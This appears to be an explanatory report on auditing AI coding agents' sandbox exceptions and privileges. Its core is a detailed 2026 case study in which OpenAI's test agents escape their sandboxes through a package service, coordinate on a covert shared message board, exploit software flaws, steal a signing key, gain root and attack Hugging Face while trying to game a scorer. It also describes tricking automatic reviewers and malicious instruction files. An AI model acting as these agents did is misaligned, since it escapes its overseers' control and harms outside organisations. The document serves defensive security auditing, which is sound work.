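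Lists of protected files can't cover everything, because trusted programs also run build scripts and tests, and an agent that couldn't change those would be of little use. Cursor warns that if a project reloads changed files automatically, the agent's changes might run before anyone can review them. Putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, along with the programs that run the files it changes, gives stronger protection. Even then, Anthropic points out, an agent with a writable project folder can still change the code in it, and that code may later run somewhere else.

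Protecting files can lead to more exceptions. Git sometimes has to replace a protected file when merging two versions of a project, and the sandbox causes the merge to fail. Claude may then offer to run Git again outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises users to approve that request or run the command by hand, which is sensible for one merge but a poor habit to teach.

### What constant approval requests do to people

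There is a strong case for exceptions. Building software often means downloading packages, and testing it may require a database or several containers, so an agent always confined to a strict sandbox couldn't finish many ordinary jobs. The usual alternative is to ask a person for approval each time. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this also harms security, because frustrated users turn the sandbox off, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand.

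In an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user for a decision, but a separate AI reviewer handled them instead. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped for a person in the other three cases.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier Anthropic report that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Users may still be reading the prompts, since a high approval rate can also mean that most requests are harmless. That is presumably why OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99% of the requests it saw. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently do object when a request gets their attention.

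Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers did coding work in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, a developer would see 50 prompts in about 700 actions.

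Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Still, the difference is so large that prompts look like a weak main defence. Cursor has also moved away from prompts. In May 2026 it stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" mode, though an empty allow list has the same effect. A week later it made automatic review its recommended default.

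Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, its reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, and testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The reviewer also examines only requests to leave the sandbox. If an agent changes a project file inside the sandbox and a trusted program runs that file later, the reviewer may never receive a request.

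### When an exception is defensible

People and automatic reviewers both miss things, so the sandbox's own limits have to provide most of the protection. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many routine requests to "fix the boundary first" instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

An exception is reasonable if the job fails without it and no smaller change would be enough. A tool that needs one more folder or website can often stay in the sandbox if access to it is added, which Anthropic recommends over excluding the tool. When a workflow needs something outside the sandbox, OpenAI suggests that a rule for a specific command is often better than expanding access generally.

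The agent must also be unable to control what the trusted tool does. It should not be able to change the program, its settings or any file the program takes instructions from. This rules out interpreters, as well as Docker Compose wherever the agent can edit the file that describes the containers. The organisation should be able to tolerate the worst thing the exception permits, because after the first few dozen approvals it can't count on anyone noticing if it happens.

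A service that checks each request can make an exception much safer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a service that handles the changes an agent sends to GitHub and attaches the credential only after checking that they are going to the permitted branch. Hardy's capabilities worked on a similar principle.

Claude Code can also give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a real key. The proxy substitutes the real key only when a request goes to an approved destination, so the command can use the key there but never holds a copy. The key's permissions at that destination stay the same, so if the key can delete a database, the agent may still be able to delete it.

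Every exception also needs an owner and an expiry date. The rules OpenAI published include a reason but no owner or expiry date, so the auditor should add both to the privilege record.

### Questions to ask about each exception

Suppose a coding agent that works on a payments repository runs a test script outside its sandbox. A developer added this exception in March 2026 because the tests needed a database on the developer's computer. In August, the team changed the tests to start their own small database. An auditor reviews the exception in December.

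| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who added it, and why? | A developer who has since changed teams, because the tests needed an outside database |
| Does that reason still apply? | No, the tests have started their own database since August |
| What does it really give? | All of the developer's access to files and the network, including keys for other projects |
| Can the agent change what the trusted tool does? | Yes, the script is in the project folder and the agent can edit it |
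| Who checks each run? | Nobody, because another rule approves the script in advance |
| Would something narrower work? | Probably, since the tests and their database can now both run inside the sandbox |
| Who else has the exception? | Every developer who downloads the project, because the rule is in its settings file |
| When did the agent last use it? | This morning |

Daily use shows that the agent runs the tests every day, not that it needs this exception to run them. The auditor should worry most that the agent can edit the script, because this turns permission to run tests into permission to do almost anything the developer can do. If the tests still needed the outside database, the team could keep the script and every file it runs where the agent can't change them. For such scripts, Anthropic suggests having the developer approve each run and review the script at the prompt. That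 could work for a weekly script, but this one runs many times a day.

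## How separate leftovers combined in the OpenAI incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. They escaped mainly through a package service that OpenAI had provided so that agents could install software. Several privileges around that service each looked minor on their own, including a credential that many agents shared and an old interface for renewing credentials. The agents combined these privileges with previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives enough detail to examine the case as an auditor would.

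### What the package service was for

OpenAI ran each training or test task in its own container. Some tasks had limited web access through a filtering service, while OpenAI intended others to run offline. Even an offline task may need extra software, so OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores software packages and fetches missing ones from public sources. The containers could then install packages without connecting to the internet directly.

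Artifactory needed an internet connection, which, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was only for downloading and installing packages. That was a reasonable choice, but it gave every container indirect access to the internet. An inventory of only direct connections would have shown a single unremarkable entry for a package server.

The containers also shared this copy of Artifactory, although OpenAI meant most agents to work in isolation. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that Artifactory does not isolate its users' activity. An agent could therefore notice which packages other agents were installing. Parisel's graph of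 agents might have omitted this link if its threshold were set high.

### A shared credential becomes a message board

Many containers held the same Artifactory credential, which OpenAI had issued for installing packages. OpenAI's timeline calls it a "reader" credential, but agents could also use it to leave files on the service. The earliest known file dates from 20 April.

On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch outside material, and the attempt left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. From 13 May, agents that found such notes began adding their own, using the service as a message board.

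None of this required a software flaw. The credential's privilege record would also have looked acceptable, since it had a known owner, a current purpose and daily use. As with Crane's token at PocketOS, an auditor would have had to check which operations the credential allowed. Installing a package requires only read access, so the credential's ability to leave files for other agents should have raised a question.

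The right to install packages was granted deliberately. The ability to write came with it, although the tasks didn't need it and nobody seems to have chosen it for them. OpenAI does not say whether it created the credential for some earlier use, so there is only weak evidence that the credential itself was a leftover.

On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory, partly thanks to information from the message board. They used server-side request forgery, a weakness that lets someone make a server send requests on their behalf. Artifactory had an internet connection and the agents did not, so it had become a confused deputy. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access around this time, but the agents kept both.

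The open routes also affected a model that OpenAI was still training. According to Simon Willison's timeline of the incident, training of this new "highly persistent" model began on 11 June. The model had access to Artifactory and could benefit from messages that earlier models had left there. It later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI lists using Artifactory for internet access among the habits the model developed in training. Closing the route afterwards could not undo that habit, so surplus access in a training sandbox may do harm long after its removal.

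### An old endpoint gives administrator rights

An endpoint is an address where a service accepts a particular kind of request. Artifactory had one, which OpenAI calls "legacy", for refreshing tokens (exchanging an existing token for a new one). It came with JFrog's product, so agents could reach it without anyone at OpenAI deciding that they should. JFrog presumably kept it for customers whose software still used it.

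On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, found a previously unknown flaw in how this endpoint checked tokens. Starting from the shared credential, they obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. They created administrator accounts for themselves and installed plugins that let them run commands on the service, which they continued to do until 4 July.

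The escalation needed the shared credential, the old endpoint and the flaw. OpenAI could not have patched a flaw it did not know about, but it could have removed the credential or the endpoint. Later events suggest that its tests needed neither. OpenAI took the credential out of new containers and blocked the endpoint on 5 and 6 July, and when it restarted its tests on 7 July, agents could still install packages.

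An auditor could have discovered this in June by trying to install a package without the credential. It would have been worth repeating the test with the refresh endpoint blocked. Being unsure whether the containers use the endpoint is enough reason to run both tests, even if no one suspects that it is faulty.

### What the July repair missed

OpenAI had an early chance to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

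The agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage late on 4 July. While investigating it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and the plugins, which showed that somebody had administrator control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had also restricted the kinds of request agents could send, rebuilt the service and reported the endpoint's flaw to JFrog. The rebuild happened to erase the message board.

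On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. On 9 July, agents obtained new tokens from the service without signing in, but could not use them to gain administrator rights.

However, Artifactory still had its internet connection, and the containers still shared it. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), less than a day after the tests resumed, an agent reached a public bug-tracking site through a different, previously unknown flaw. By that afternoon agents had a new message board. This time they wrote messages as folder names, and the service let them create the folders without any credential. Wijk and colleagues note that agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

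The responders had treated the case as a break-in and closed the path to administrator rights. That repair did not restore the separate barriers meant to keep agents apart from each other and off the internet. Some staff knew enough to see this gap, since one team had noticed the message board in May and others had linked it to the scan in June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered.

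A simple check on 6 July could have caught half of the problem by testing whether one container could leave anything on the service that another could read. If it could, the agents could communicate again, and the test required no knowledge of any flaw. The internet route was harder to find by testing because it depended on an unknown flaw, but an auditor could still have recorded it as indirect reach.

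### From Artifactory to Hugging Face

On 9 July, an agent gained root access on the virtual machine hosting its container and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then got out by exploiting Artifactory, the package service. Since the controls blocked even an agent with root access, the agents probably depended on the package service to get out.

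Once online, agents looked for material related to ExploitGym. On 10 July, one found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. These credentials were also leftovers, but they belonged to people outside OpenAI, so no audit of OpenAI's sandbox could have removed them.

The agents combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's handling of datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained root on at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They used further credentials from those servers to extend their access. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

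The message board made this a collective effort. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used it between 8 and 13 July, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack began, more than 90% took part.

OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as cheating, in which agents looked for solutions instead of solving the tasks. The agents weren't trying to harm Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, they seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out the hidden text they had to submit, but expected the scorer to reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained the text, so they could have submitted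 their answers days earlier.

### The key that earlier agents left behind

On 13 July, agents exploited another unknown flaw in Artifactory, in how it processed a certain type of package. This let them run code on the service and take the key it used to sign administrator tokens. Anyone with that key could issue a token that Artifactory would accept.

Six days later, agents running a different model in a separate test run found the key material in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read without signing in. Earlier agents had left it there with the code for using it, so the later agents did not need a new flaw to gain administrator access. OpenAI points out that they did not have to keep a hidden foothold in the service because they could create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them.

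Nobody at OpenAI had granted this access. An accurate privilege record would have listed the owner as "unknown" and left the purpose blank. Although the access was less than a week old, it was an inherited privilege because it came from what earlier agents had done. A patch for the 13 July flaw would not have removed it. OpenAI would have had to replace the signing key, but on 13 July it did not yet know that anyone had stolen the key.

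Agents then became administrators of an OpenAI research cluster, a group of machines that runs containers. That same day, they read 956 entries in a credential store. A separate group of agents gained root on one of the host machines through CVE-2026-53362, a Linux kernel flaw that was already public. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the service without patching this "weeks-old" flaw. Green calls the July repair a "band-aid".

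An alert about unusual use of Artifactory's roles finally led OpenAI to stop the tests on 19 July. Over the following hours, responders disabled 311 storage areas in Artifactory that agents had used for messages. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Any account they missed would have been available to the next agent, just as the key had been. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this environment.

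### The browser that ran as root

A simpler case from OpenAI's training shows the same behaviour. OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make its "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment widely and found that its browser had root privileges. It used the browser to give itself root access, then modified the necessary process to change the time.

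OpenAI does not say who set the browser to run as root or why. It may have been convenient when somebody first set up the environment, as it often is with containers. A browser doesn't need root access to publish a post, so the privilege was unnecessary whatever the reason for it. The agent did not need an unknown flaw, and an auditor who listed the account each program in the sandbox ran under would have found the problem in minutes.

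The agent's reward for completing the task encouraged the model to look for similar access in later tasks, and OpenAI found that such probing increased over one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack. OpenAI also admits that it can't ensure every training task is solvable as intended, because its runs are so large and small faults are common. Some agents will therefore always meet a task that seems to require something they don't have, so it matters a great deal whether their sandbox contains surplus privileges.

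### Which steps depended on leftovers

The table lists the access that was already available separately from the flaws that agents exploited. Surplus access counts as a leftover in the table even where OpenAI deliberately chose the underlying service.

| Step | Access already available | Software flaw | Without that access |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message board, May | Shared credential that could write | None | The notes would have failed |
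| Internet access, 26 May | Artifactory's internet connection | A weakness in Artifactory | This route would have failed |
| Administrator rights, 26 June | Shared credential and old endpoint | Previously unknown | The escalation would have failed |
| Internet access, 8 July | Artifactory's internet connection | Previously unknown | This route would have failed |
| Second message board, 8 July | Folders that anyone could create | None reported | The board would have failed in this form |
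| Theft of the signing key, 13 July | Ordinary package handling, and the internet connection | Previously unknown | Uncertain, because agents also used outside material |
| Administrator rights, 19 July | Stolen key left in readable storage | None needed | This escalation would have failed |
| Root on a host, 19 July | None identified | Public, but unpatched | It could have gone ahead |

Most of the steps would have failed in the form they took, but the agents might have found other routes, because an agent whose route is blocked looks for another. The agents switched to a new flaw within two days of the July repair, and they used folder names instead of files when they needed a new message board.

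The rows also differ in how easily an auditor could have acted on them. Removing the shared credential and the old endpoint disrupted OpenAI's work very little, as the quick restart of its tests showed. Artifactory's internet connection was in use, so cutting it would have meant choosing packages in advance or finding another way to supply them. By the definitions used here, the connection was a designed privilege of Artifactory that the agents had only through indirect reach, so a narrow search for old or forgotten access would not have led to its removal.

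Leftover privileges mattered even less in some of OpenAI's other tests, which had web access by design. On 26 May, agents with this access found six Hugging Face user tokens that were already public, and used them to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face for further web requests. No privilege on OpenAI's side was obviously left over, but the agents could still misuse other people's accounts through the access OpenAI had intended them to have. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

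The agents' behaviour contributed to every row. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. Easier tasks, or a way to give up, would probably have kept many agents from exploring Artifactory.

OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. If the same reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. This estimate is rough because agents influenced each other, and even a few attackers could have mattered, since a single agent started the main message board. Changing the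 models' behaviour would have made an attack much less likely, but everything that made it possible would still have been in place.

### What the investigators and JFrog concluded

OpenAI attributes the misaligned behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its main security recommendation is to have several independent controls for each goal, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. The Artifactory case fits OpenAI's warning that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that people miss when they assess each weakness separately.

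The word "rare" is harder to accept, because the elements of the incident were not unusual, though this particular combination may have been. OpenAI says that agents had used Artifactory in unintended ways since April and that probing of this kind had become more frequent in training. Green adds that Anthropic has discovered similar incidents. Auditors should therefore plan for agents that try whatever they can reach.

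JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the "first security event". That probably refers to the outage in July, because agents had held administrator rights since 26 June. Fast patching is valuable once somebody has found a flaw, but agents had used the endpoint's flaw for more than a week before anyone reported it, and they moved to another one two days after the report. JFrog also has a commercial reason to emphasise quick fixes rather than the number of flaws in its product.

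JFrog's other lesson, that even an upload credential "left behind" can give agents a shared memory, is partly right. The credential let agents write to the service when they only needed to install packages. But OpenAI says it gave many containers the same credential by design, so nobody had simply forgotten it. The credential also doesn't explain the second message board, which agents built after OpenAI had removed it from new containers. JFrog's more general advice, to assume that agents will find and use any accessible resource, applies to both boards.

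Wijk and colleagues pay more attention to what the agents did together. They conclude that the collective reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to provide information for others. Write access to the shared message board was therefore one of the most consequential privileges in the sandbox, though few auditors would have ranked it above root access.

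The investigation can't establish whether better sandboxing would have prevented the attack. OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, so it didn't cover the first message board, the reuse of the key or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They found no case of the model lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages probably depend less on the model's honesty than the descriptions of motives do, because the investigators also had the contents of the message board.

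### Would new flaws have been enough anyway?

A sceptic can argue that the leftovers hardly mattered, because the agents found one unknown flaw after another and would have used something else if OpenAI had removed the old endpoint. Green's summary partly supports this, since it attributes the agents' first way out to a chain of previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*, by the Italian firm noze, counts nine published Artifactory flaws connected with the incident, eight of them credited to OpenAI researchers.

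Stronger isolation has similar limits. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits, in which a model built for cybersecurity work repeatedly escaped from a virtual machine. The tester concluded that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain such an agent because too much of the machine is open to attack. Even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display gives the agent more to attack.

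As with AF_ALG, putting software out of an agent's reach protects against flaws in it that nobody has found yet. The flaws in Artifactory gave agents internet access only because Artifactory was online. If OpenAI had supplied packages from a server with no outside connection, an agent that took complete control of that server would still have needed another way out. On 9 July, OpenAI's other network controls stopped an agent that had root.

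The sceptic is right about the narrower remedy. Removing the shared credential and the refresh endpoint in the spring would probably have prevented the escalation of 26 June, but not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI made those two changes on 5 and 6 July, and the attack still began a few days later. The model had by then been trained with the old routes open, so an earlier clean-up might have done more good, but nobody can know how much.

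A broader remedy that removed Artifactory's internet connection and stopped agents from leaving anything there for others to read would have had a better chance. Each agent would then have had to find new flaws without the credentials and methods that others had posted, though some might have managed it. JFrog puts the computing behind the full chain of events at three million GPU hours, which suggests how much effort went into a route that people had left partly open. But these two privileges were in daily use and mostly intended, so the audit would have had to question current access as well as old access.

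Even the broader remedy has a limit, because agents need some services to do their work. Green reports that OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model in late September 2026 after an agent used DNS to reach a remote chatbot. DNS translates website names into network addresses, and much ordinary software depends on it. In a later passage of the essay, quoted by Willison (2026), Green compares the shared package store to email, Slack and shared documents, through which separately deployed agents could pass instructions to one another. A company can remove its agents' access to a package store, but an agent that answers email still has to read messages from outside.

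## Deciding what to keep, narrow or remove

OpenAI's agents needed to install packages, but they did not need a credential that also let them leave files for other agents. Many inventory entries likewise combine access an agent needs with access it doesn't. The auditor can judge each entry by how much harm the privilege allows, how far it reaches, whether the current task needs it and who is responsible for it. Harm and reach determine which entries to deal with first, and need and ownership mostly determine whether to keep, narrow or remove them.

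### Ranking by harm and reach

To judge harm, the auditor identifies the worst action the privilege allows and asks whether anyone could undo it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a rough scale that weights reading at 1, writing at 3 and administering (changing settings or permissions) at 9. They deliberately leave out confidentiality, so reading customers' bank details scores the same as reading a public web page.

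To protect confidentiality, they follow a rule from Meta and forbid an agent to combine three things in one session: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. An agent with all three could follow a stranger's instructions to publish private files. Removing access partway through the session doesn't make the combination safe, because what the agent has read stays in its context. A privilege that looks minor by itself should rank high if it gives an agent the last of the three.

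*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measures a permission's reach by counting the operations it allows, the operations that change something and the services it covers, and by checking whether it includes administrative functions. Xu applied these measures to Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables. Microsoft gives almost every permission in Graph, its interface to customers' data and accounts, a privilege level from 1 to 4. For one Graph task, an agent could use either of two permissions, both at level 4. One reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11, so an auditor who ranked permissions by level alone would miss the difference.

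The four measures can also conflict. To read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent can use either a BigQuery permission or a read-only permission for Google's whole cloud platform. The BigQuery permission covers fewer operations (286 versus 565), but 144 of them change something, compared with 61 by Xu's count for the read-only permission. Xu found no single smallest choice for about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones. These tasks were generated from the tables, so the rates could differ for agents' real work.

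Xu advises organisations to show such alternatives to whoever approves the access. For the same reason, an auditor should record harm and reach separately instead of multiplying them into one score. The auditor can sort entries by their worst action, put the ones that would be hardest to undo at the top, and use reach to order entries of similar severity. Six of the invented coding agent's 40 privileges might rank like this:

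| Privilege | Worst action | Reach | Does the task need it? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed release | Puts an old version on live servers | Every customer of the payments service | Yes, when a release fails | Head of the payments team |
| Start jobs through the ticket system | Runs a job with the ticket system's privileges | Whatever those jobs can change | No | Unknown |
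| Read an old test database | Discloses customer data, if anyone copied real records into it | One database | No | Unknown |
| Restart the shared test server | Interrupts other teams' tests | Every team that uses the server | Yes, when a test hangs | Platform team |
| Send records to the log server | Adds false records | The five systems behind the log server | Yes | Platform team |
| Search another team's shared folder | Reads that team's drafts | One folder | No | Head of the other team |

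The person responsible for a privilege must also be able to control it. Surapani and colleagues argue that a person should be able to see what an agent did with delegated authority, intervene while the agent is working and contest the result. If the named owner can't see the logs or switch the privilege off, the auditor should look for someone who can.

### What a 90-day rule gets wrong

The easiest rule to automate is to remove every privilege that has gone unused for a set period. With a period of 90 days, the rule removes 22 of the coding agent's 40 privileges and makes three mistakes.

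| | Remove what went unused for 90 days | Remove what the task doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges removed | 22 | 23 |
| Needed but removed | 1 | 0 |
| Privileges kept | 18 | 17 |
| Unneeded but kept | 2 | 0 |
| Use rate afterwards | 100% | 94% |

It wrongly removes the privilege for undoing a failed release, and it wrongly keeps two that give access to another team's folder and an old package server. Asking whether the agent needs each privilege corrects all three mistakes. The payments team explains that a release could fail at any time, so the first privilege stays. The other two can go because the agent can get the same documents and packages elsewhere.

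The use rate is misleading here. It is 18/18 after the 90-day rule but 16/17 after the better review, because the agent still has a privilege it hasn't needed lately. A longer period wouldn't solve the problem. A year of logs might include a failed release, but it would also include more occasions when the agent tried something unnecessary that happened to work.

Usage data is still a good reason to start a review. Parkinson and colleagues suggest using an audit to identify unused privileges for possible removal and frequently requested ones for possible permanent access, with the owner deciding in both cases. They point out that regular use does not prove that an agent can safely have a privilege all the time.

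### Testing need by taking a privilege away

People can be wrong about what a task needs, so their answers are worth checking by experiment. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a suitable test for the instruction files that coding agents read in a repository. An attacker can use such a file to make an agent request access it doesn't need.

In this method, a language model first lists the permissions requested in the file. The testing program, Aletheia, runs the agent on a task with all of those permissions. It then restores the project to its original state and runs the same task with one permission missing. If both results pass the same functional tests, the task did not need that permission. In one example, a file contains an instruction to upload an archive before renaming a function. The agent can still rename the function when the sandbox blocks the upload, so the connection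 was unnecessary.

In the evaluation, the method flagged all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. It took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22 per file. These figures show how well it detects malicious instructions, and it might do better or worse at sorting inherited privileges. At that price, though, an auditor could afford to test every entry on a list of 40.

A result holds only for the task tested. An auditor who tried the coding agent only on an ordinary bug fix would see no sign that the agent ever needs to undo a release. The people responsible for the agent therefore have to give the auditor rare tasks to test as well as common ones.

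Testing privileges one at a time can also mislead when two of them do the same job. If an agent can reach both an old and a current package server, it may pass when the auditor blocks either one, because it can use the other. Each server then looks unnecessary, but removing both would leave the agent with no way to get packages. Shi and colleagues restore the full set of privileges before each test, which makes sense for finding suspicious requests. An auditor who plans to remove several privileges should also test the agent with all of them removed at once.

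### Five possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The present task doesn't need the privilege | Someone may depend on it without knowing |
| Narrow | The task needs only part of what a role, key or tool allows | The service may not offer a narrower version |
| Grant per task | The agent needs it only occasionally | Somebody has to recognise when it is needed |
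| Put behind an approving service | The worst action would be hard to undo | The service has privileges of its own to audit |
| Keep, with an owner and an expiry date | The agent needs it constantly, and the organisation could tolerate the worst action | Renewal can become a formality |

For the coding agent, the first decision applies to 23 privileges, all inherited. Some of these are outside the sandbox. For example, the platform team has to change how the log server forwards its records to stop the agent from starting jobs through the ticket system.

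The agent needs the other three inherited privileges, but two of them should be narrowed. The agent sends records to the log server every day, so the platform team lets it keep that privilege, becomes the privilege's owner and gives it the same expiry date as the agent's task. The agent fetches packages through a build tool's shared account, which can also upload them, so the platform team gives it a separate read-only account instead. The agent restarts the shared test server only when a test hangs, so it now receives that privilege for a single task and loses it afterwards.

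Someone has now chosen each of these privileges for the present task, which makes them designed privileges. The review reduced the agent's inherited privileges from 26 to zero.

A designed privilege may also need tighter control. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding actions whose misuse nobody could undo, or requiring approval for each use, because a time limit is little help when data can leak in seconds. If the agent rolled back a release unnecessarily, customers might make payments on the wrong version of the software before anyone noticed. The payments team therefore lets the agent undo releases only through a service that accepts one kind of request, to restore the previous version, and only after a release has failed.

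Sometimes the organisation can't make a change yet. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) proposes a lasting record for each case in which a coding agent has too much authority. The record stays open until someone narrows the authority, adds a missing control, accepts the risk or verifies that the problem is gone. Accepting a risk can be reasonable, but the decision needs an expiry date, or it will become another grandfathered exception.

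### Granting privileges for one task

Even a privilege the agent needs today may be unnecessary an hour later. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes access that was justified for one step of a job but remains available afterward. In its example, an agent changes a timeout setting in one file and then has to update a second file. The paper's proposed system, Portico, grants access to the second file only for that step. The agent can request only the kinds of access already declared in the job's rules.

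The largest gains in the 2026 studies come from matching privileges to the task instead of the job role. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) used 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labeled with the permissions it required out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 tasks to predict these permissions from the task description, then tested it on the other 100.

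Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk. Limiting agents to the permissions their department might need reduced the total weight by 27.9%. Adding the model's prediction increased the reduction to 84.4%. Both reductions are measured against an agent with all 15 permissions, and they include any removed permissions that the task required.

That last point matters because 23% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that the system would be fit for enforcement only if this share was below 10% and precision, which falls when the model grants unnecessary permissions, was at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Anthropic's much larger Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, withheld a required permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. With comparable settings, the small model's rates were 21% and 23%.

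Noyan doubts that a better model would help much, because some permissions are too broad. A quarter of the unnecessary grants were for one permission that allows reading any database, however sensitive. Splitting it into separate permissions for sensitive and ordinary data would let the system grant one without the other. An auditor can prepare for the split by listing the two kinds of data separately in the inventory.

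Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible method, which they call elastic least privilege. The agent has a few privileges permanently and can borrow others, up to a limit its owner sets. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, at this rate:

cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed privileges

Here w is the weight for reading, writing or administering, and h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. Suppose an agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted text and one of the three elements of a forbidden combination. Then φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5, so borrowing the right to read code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units of the budget a minute. If the agent also borrows the right to change a public repository, φ rises to 2/3 and s to 3, and the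 two rights together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The system refuses the third element whatever the budget.

In a simulated example by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent reads the code first, then borrows write access for six minutes and returns both privileges, at a cost of 93 units. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the outset would have cost 240. In a second example, a malicious bug report leads the agent to collect private code. The rising cost stops it after eight repositories, but a fixed ban on the combination of privileges it would need prevents it from publishing them. The researchers present both examples as illustrations and have not tested the system, so a fixed ban on the worst combinations, its simplest idea, is also the most dependable for an auditor.

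### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

These decisions matter more because agents don't reliably avoid privileges they don't need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), six of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. Each of the 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three tools have ordinary privileges and three have more than the task requires. The ordinary tools sometimes return a temporary error, such as a lost connection. A run counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool while it still has an ordinary one to try.

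Errors with ordinary tools caused most of the use of powerful ones, at least for some models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios. It switched to one in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 more after trying two. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest overall rate of powerful tool use, at 64.9%, while three models stayed below 10%.

General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After one such method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues had more success with training aimed at privileges, which reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, also trained a small model for restraint, and cases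 of excess authority fell by 7 percentage points across 400 tasks. They concluded that such training can't replace permission checks and sandboxing.

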